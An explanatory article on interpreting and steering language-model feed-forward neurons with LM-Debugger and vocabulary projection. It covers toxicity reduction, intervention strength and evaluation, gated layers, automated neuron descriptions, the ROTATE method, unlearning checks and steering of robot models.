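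Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, reached a similar result in a different way. DPO, a fine-tuning method that trains a model to prefer one of two continuations, lowered the toxicity score of GPT-2 medium from 0.545 to 0.210. When Yang and colleagues skipped the DPO training and just gave the model's 256 most toxic neurons the activations they have after DPO, the score fell only to 0.465, a drop 24% as large as DPO's. In three larger models, the figure was between 2.5% and 16.5%.

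Turning harmless vectors up works better. In an earlier version of their study, *GloSS over Toxicity* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2025), they multiplied the activations of non-toxic vectors in GPT-2 medium by ten, and toxicity fell as they included more vectors. This supports switching vectors on, but the effect doesn't come only from promoting words. The "non-toxic" vectors were those least similar to the toxic direction, and some of them promote swear words when their coefficients are negative and suppress those words when their coefficients are positive. Switching a vector on can therefore suppress words that do not appear in LM-Debugger's lists.

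Switching off a value vector has a weak effect, but subtracting it can have a stronger one. Setting a coefficient to zero removes only what the neuron was adding, which may be very little, while subtraction pushes the representation away from the vector's direction even if the neuron was inactive. Lee and colleagues subtracted a multiple of a single toxic value vector from the hidden representation at the last layer of GPT-2 medium. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.305, and perplexity rose only to 23.3. After "Holy", the model's top choices changed from swear words to "Cow" and "Grail". LM-Debugger has no setting for subtraction, so a user who wants less of a concept will usually do better to switch on vectors for an alternative.

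### How strong an intervention should be

The toxicity test does not measure the side effects of LM-Debugger's "on" setting. Geva and colleagues used a fixed coefficient of 3 in that test, which they describe as relatively high. LM-Debugger instead uses the layer's maximum coefficient, which changes with the input. In the trace where L17D4005 has a coefficient of 9.79, switching on any other vector in that layer would give it a coefficient of at least 9.79, over three times the one they tested. The effect also depends on the length of the value vector.

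A strong intervention affects more than the words on the list. Because of layer normalisation, a large addition shrinks everything else in the hidden representation, including the grammar and topic of the sentence. For example, if the representation has a length of 100 and the intervention adds a vector of length 75 at a right angle to it, the total length becomes 125, and after rescaling the original content has 80% of its former weight.

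The value vectors also stay on after the model has written the word they promote. Vectors for "good" keep promoting "good", which may be why one of the restaurant reviews uses it four times. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) measures this problem in Llama 3.1 8B, using a different technique that adds a direction to the hidden representation. Steering against toxicity at every token raised perplexity from 23.0 to 48.6 and a measure of repeated three-word sequences from 0.01 to 0.12. When the intervention acted on only about a fifth of the tokens, perplexity rose to 27.2.

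Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026) argue in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* that a fixed strength steers some inputs too much and others too little. They got better results in nearly all their tests by computing the strength from the model's current state. The strength of LM-Debugger's "on" setting also varies with the input, but only because it depends on the strongest neuron in the layer, whose activation has little to do with how much steering the text needs.

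### Checking an intervention

Before relying on an intervention, a user should choose the vectors and their strength on one group of prompts and test the result on another. If there are too few prompts for this, the groups can take turns as the test set. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) split 16 text openings into five groups, chose the strength on four and scored it on the fifth, then repeated this until every group had served as the test. It also helps to look at individual prompts as well as the average, because steering moves some of them the wrong way, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) documents. A few prompts unrelated to the concept will show whether the intervention also introduces it into other text.

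The next step is to try several strengths. LM-Debugger's panel can only switch each vector on or off, so the user can adjust the strength by switching vectors on one at a time and stopping when the effect is large enough. Finer steps require changing the code.

The same prompts should then be run with random value vectors switched on, matched in number, layer and approximate length. Random changes can also affect the model. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction shifted the trait under study by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another, although the intended direction had larger effects. When Duan and colleagues removed random directions from the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, toxicity barely changed but perplexity rose from 10.6 to 13.8. Several random sets are better than one, since any single set may be unusual.

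Fluency needs its own score because incoherent text can still score high for the concept. When *Steerable by Design* (2026) tested one common steering method, doubling the strength raised the concept score from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times that strength, the concept score was still rising even though the output was no longer coherent. A simple rating is enough to detect this, such as the one in *From Stories to Features* (2026), which gives 0 to incomprehensible or repetitive text, 1 to text with noticeable errors and 2 to almost perfect text. The user should apply it to continuations much longer than ten tokens, and also to the unsteered output, since GPT-2 doesn't always write fluently on its own.

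## Using the method on newer models

LM-Debugger has had a modest following, but the method behind it, vocabulary projection, has spread widely. Bar-Ilan University's research site lists 26 Scopus citations for the paper by Geva and colleagues, and some of the citing researchers may never have run the tool. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 200 papers and treats vocabulary projection as one of six standard ways to find the parts of a model behind a behaviour. Researchers now apply it to the outputs of attention heads as well as to neurons and hidden representations. Newer models differ from GPT-2 in two ways that affect how reliable the resulting word lists are.

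### Gated layers and separate word matrices

A GPT-2 neuron has a single key, and its coefficient never falls far below zero. Llama, Gemma and Mistral models use gated feed-forward layers instead. Each neuron has two input vectors, g_i and u_i, and its coefficient is a product:

FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i v_i, where m_i = f(x · g_i) (x · u_i).

The layer's output is still a sum of value vectors, so their word lists can be computed as before, but the vectors' coefficients are now often negative. Each coefficient is the product of two factors. The first, called the gate, is mostly positive and controls whether the neuron fires, while the second can just as easily be negative. If the gate is 2 and the second factor is −1.5, the coefficient is −3, and a token with a static score of −0.2 gains 0.6. A neuron with a negative coefficient therefore promotes the words at the bottom of its list.

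Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in Gemma 2 2B that promotes different words depending on the sign of its coefficient. On a line of computer code full of comparison and minus signs, the coefficient was 2.76, and with a positive coefficient the neuron promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". On a sentence beginning "Still, it wasn't until 1817", the coefficient was −4.53, and the neuron promoted words such as "wasn't", "until" and "waiting". A user of LM-Debugger would see only the first function, and a trace would put the second sub-update near the bottom even though it is larger in magnitude.

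The other difference is that Llama 3.1 8B has separate matrices for turning input tokens into vectors and for scoring output tokens, while GPT-2 and Gemma 2 use one matrix for both. In an early layer, the hidden representation is still close to the input token's vector, which a separate output matrix may not be able to decode as a shared one can. This makes early layers harder to read in models with separate matrices, so Avrahamy and colleagues ran their main tests on layers 4 and 18 of Gemma, but on layers 18 and 22 of Llama's 32.

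### Describing neurons automatically

Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 feed-forward neurons, too many for a person to read their token lists one by one. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) used a language model instead. They normalised each value vector, projected it to the vocabulary, and passed the 50 highest- and 50 lowest-scoring tokens to GPT-4o mini, which summarised them in a sentence.

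The more common approach is to give the language model passages that strongly activate the neuron. The two approaches can give different answers, because the text that activates a neuron need not resemble the words it promotes. One neuron in the paper responds to sentences about business and competition but promotes the concept of war. A reader needs both facts to see that it helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

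Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore tested each description in two ways:

- **Input test:** a language model reads the description and writes five sentences that should activate the neuron and five that should not. The description passes if average activation is higher on the first five.
- **Output test:** the researchers force the neuron to fire while the model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same with two random neurons. A language model then has to pick the set of texts that matches the description. Guessing would succeed a third of the time.

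They ran the tests on 2,560 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and on features from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. The table gives the percentage of descriptions that passed. Its GPT-2 columns cover autoencoder features of the feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small.

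| Basis of the description | Llama neurons, input test | GPT-2 features, input test | GPT-2 features, output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating passages | 85.6 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| Vocabulary projection | 71.2 | 6.3 | 38.3 |
| Tokens whose scores change when the neuron or feature is amplified | 74.0 | 6.1 | 36.5 |
| Passages and projection | 86.7 | 51.2 | 38.1 |
| Passages and score changes | 87.2 | 51.1 | 40.3 |

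The 71.2% for projection is less impressive given that a useless description of a neuron would pass about half the time, since one of the two averages is nearly always higher. Autoencoder features are inactive on most text, and a feature that stays at zero on all ten sentences fails the test, which probably explains the much lower scores for GPT-2.

On the output test, projection did better than activating passages for the Llama neurons. It also beat a version of the passage method that generates several descriptions and keeps the best, even though that version had the highest input score of all (89.8%). For GPT-2 in the table, projection's advantage is within the margin of error, and for autoencoder features from Llama's feed-forward layers, projection scored lower than passages (48.2% against 49.6%). Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results overall, though the output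 scores for feed-forward layers stayed low, at around 50% or less.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also estimate that, for the feed-forward neurons of Gemma 2 2B, projection takes about 140 times less computation than collecting activating passages, even when the passages come from a small sample of text. The results suggest that LM-Debugger's word lists are a better guide to what a neuron will do when switched on than to which texts will activate it.

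### Separating the concepts in one neuron

A polysemantic neuron represents several unrelated concepts, so a single description fits it poorly. Avrahamy and colleagues developed ROTATE, a method that splits such a neuron's weights into parts, each with a more coherent word list. It needs only the model's weights, not any text.

ROTATE relies on kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from a few extreme values. For token scores z with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

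Kurt(z) = mean of ((z − μ)/σ)⁴ − 3,

which is zero for a bell curve. Because of the fourth power, a few outliers can dominate the result. If 20 tokens in a vocabulary of 50,000 score ten standard deviations above the mean, they alone add 4 to the kurtosis. A vector that strongly promotes a small family of words therefore has high kurtosis.

To check that high kurtosis indicates a single concept, Avrahamy and colleagues used "concept vectors", which are value vectors that each promote one clear concept. Hong and colleagues had found these in Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. The median concept vector had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama, and 95% in OLMo. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the clear word lists that distinguish concept vectors come from the same token scores used to calculate kurtosis. High kurtosis can also arise without any concept,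 because some tokens were so rare in training that their vectors have extreme lengths. ROTATE has to exclude these tokens.

Starting from a neuron's weight vector w, ROTATE searches for a vector v that has high kurtosis but still points in a similar direction. It multiplies w by a matrix R = I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², which changes the direction of w but not its length. (Strictly speaking, this is a reflection rather than a rotation.) It then adjusts h step by step to minimise

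L = −λ log(1 + Kurt(z)) + 1 − cos(v, w),

where z now holds the token scores of v. The first term rewards high kurtosis, the rest penalises moving away from w, and λ sets the balance. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vector a vocabulary channel.

Running the search again would mostly find the same channel, so ROTATE masks the tokens that stood out in one channel before searching for the next. It repeats this 50 times. In a test with 20 rounds, the channels left 22% of the original vector's length unexplained with masking, compared with 81% without it.

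#### How well the channels describe a neuron

The main test examined the gate vectors, which help determine when a neuron fires. A language model described each channel from its top 50 tokens and the passages that activated it most. The model then wrote some examples that fit the description and some that did not. A channel counted as faithful if the neuron responded significantly more to the examples that fit.

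Between 46% and 71% of ROTATE's channels passed, depending on the model and layer. In Gemma, more than half failed. Of the autoencoder features most closely aligned with each neuron, 33% to 49% passed, compared with 17% to 25% of random channels. ROTATE did better in every layer tested, but the autoencoders were at some disadvantage because they had been trained to break down hidden representations, not neuron weights.

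The results by layer fit the difference in word matrices. In Llama, about 50% of channels passed in layers 4 and 8, and 71% in layer 18. In Gemma, which has a shared matrix, the figure stayed between 43% and 47% from layer 2 to layer 24.

Avrahamy and colleagues also removed individual channels from the weights. Removing the channel that best matched a passage reduced the neuron's activation on that passage to nearly zero, while removing a different channel barely changed it. This is good evidence that the channels separate the different reasons a neuron fires.

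The test for value vectors was less direct. It inserted the vector into a prompt that leads the model to repeat what it is given, and counted how often the output contained a channel's top tokens. Removing that channel reduced the count by 87% to 90%. Removing another channel from the same neuron raised it by 14% to 24% on average, but the effect varied widely between channels, with standard deviations of 55 to 60 percentage points. The test shows what the model can decode from an isolated vector, which doesn't establish what the neuron contributes to ordinary text.

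#### What this means for LM-Debugger's lists

A simpler way to split a neuron is to take the top 50 tokens of its plain projection as the first concept, mask them, take the next 50, and so on. Avrahamy and colleagues tried this on 20 Gemma neurons. 10% of the resulting groups were faithful, compared with 17% to 24% for random channels. In a second test, a language model had to choose which of five descriptions explained why a neuron had fired on a passage. It chose correctly 4% of the time with these groups and 55% to 60% of the time with ROTATE, compared with 20% by chance.

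The experiment suggests that reading further down a list is a bad way to find a neuron's other concepts. It does not show that LM-Debugger's lists are meaningless. It used gate vectors, while LM-Debugger lists the tokens of value vectors, and it did not include GPT-2.

Most of the words in ROTATE's channels differ from those in the plain list. In a sample of 20 gate vectors from Gemma, 97% of the channels' top tokens ranked outside the first 200 in the plain projection, and their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000. If value vectors behave similarly, a keyword search in LM-Debugger will miss many neurons involved in a concept.

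However, the plain list would still be the right place to look for a neuron's direct effect on token scores. A token in the middle of that list gets no particular boost, even if it is at the top of one channel, because the rest of the vector cancels that channel's effect. Such a channel could affect the output only through later layers.

### Testing what training has changed

Word lists can also help show whether training has removed something from a model or only stopped the model from using it. Hong and colleagues developed their concept vectors to test unlearning, the removal of specific knowledge from a model. A model that no longer answers questions about a topic may still have the knowledge in its weights. According to Avrahamy and colleagues, disabling concept vectors makes a model worse at producing knowledge about the concepts they encode, so checking whether unlearning has altered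 these vectors tests it without relying on the model's answers.

Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium with DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. The toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every parameter vector, including the value vectors that promote swear words, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The toxic vectors were less active after training, and reactivating them made the model toxic again.

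The two models' word lists would therefore look practically the same, although one model is much less toxic than the other. To see the difference, a user would have to compare traces, which show the coefficients.

Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO works by bypassing the toxic vectors. Yang and colleagues, who include Lee, found evidence against this as the main explanation. Besides testing the 256 most toxic neurons, they used a word list to find neurons with at least one toxic token among their top ten. There were 59 such neurons in GPT-2 medium, 14 in Mistral 7B, 7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 3 in Gemma 2 2B. Setting these neurons to their post-DPO activations produced about 20% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, and less than 2% in each of the other models.

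Most of the reduction in toxicity came from small changes spread across the feed-forward layers. Between 52% and 58% of neurons pushed less towards toxicity after training, and the rest pushed more. Searching for toxic words would have found almost none of the neurons in the first group. Yang and colleagues then changed all the neurons in that group at once, including those whose value vectors point away from toxicity. This lowered toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. It also made the models somewhat worse at continuing Wikipedia sentences.

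### Steering robots

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movement commands. Developers usually build them from a model that handles images and text, and reuse some rare vocabulary tokens as codes for movements. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined whether value vectors still show patterns of ordinary words after this training. They used the rule from the original annotation study, which requires four of a vector's top 30 tokens to share a pattern, on the robot model π0 and the model it was built from. Meaningful value vectors were about as common in both, even though π0 outputs only movements.

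They then selected groups of 10 or 20 value vectors related to "fast" or "slow" in another model, OpenVLA, and fixed their coefficients during ten simulated tasks. The robot arm moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" vectors than with the "slow" ones. A similar experiment with "up" vectors worked much better when the researchers changed only late layers (average displacement 0.086) than when they changed only early ones (0.007).

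The results on a real robot arm were mixed. In ten runs of each setting, vectors for "low" produced the lowest movements and vectors for "slow" the slowest, while random vectors made little difference. Adding the word to the instruction had a weaker effect than switching on the vectors. But the vectors for "high" and "fast" gave about the same results as no intervention. Häon and colleagues suggest the model may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast. In the speed test, the robot carried out only the unsteered commands, and the researchers compared these with the commands the steered model would have given, so the test doesn't show how the arm would behave if it followed the steered commands throughout a task.

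The evidence is thinner for robots that navigate buildings. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) studied DualVLN, a navigation model that outputs arrow symbols instead of words such as "left". After navigation training, the model still had value vectors with direction words among their top 20 tokens. Setting the coefficients of "forward" vectors to 10 and those of "turn" vectors to −10 increased forward movements by 3.2% and reduced left turns by 19.3%, but reduced right turns by only 0.8%. Promoting "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. The changes are in the expected direction, but they come from only five episodes, and most are small.

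The same paper reports a much larger improvement in real buildings, from 37.2% to 74.4% of trials completed. Makowski and colleagues achieved this without value vectors, by adding a direction to the hidden representation of a different model, AwareVLN, to make it reason before acting. An operator switched on the added direction only after the robot had failed, and the 74.4% includes the trials it had already completed without help.
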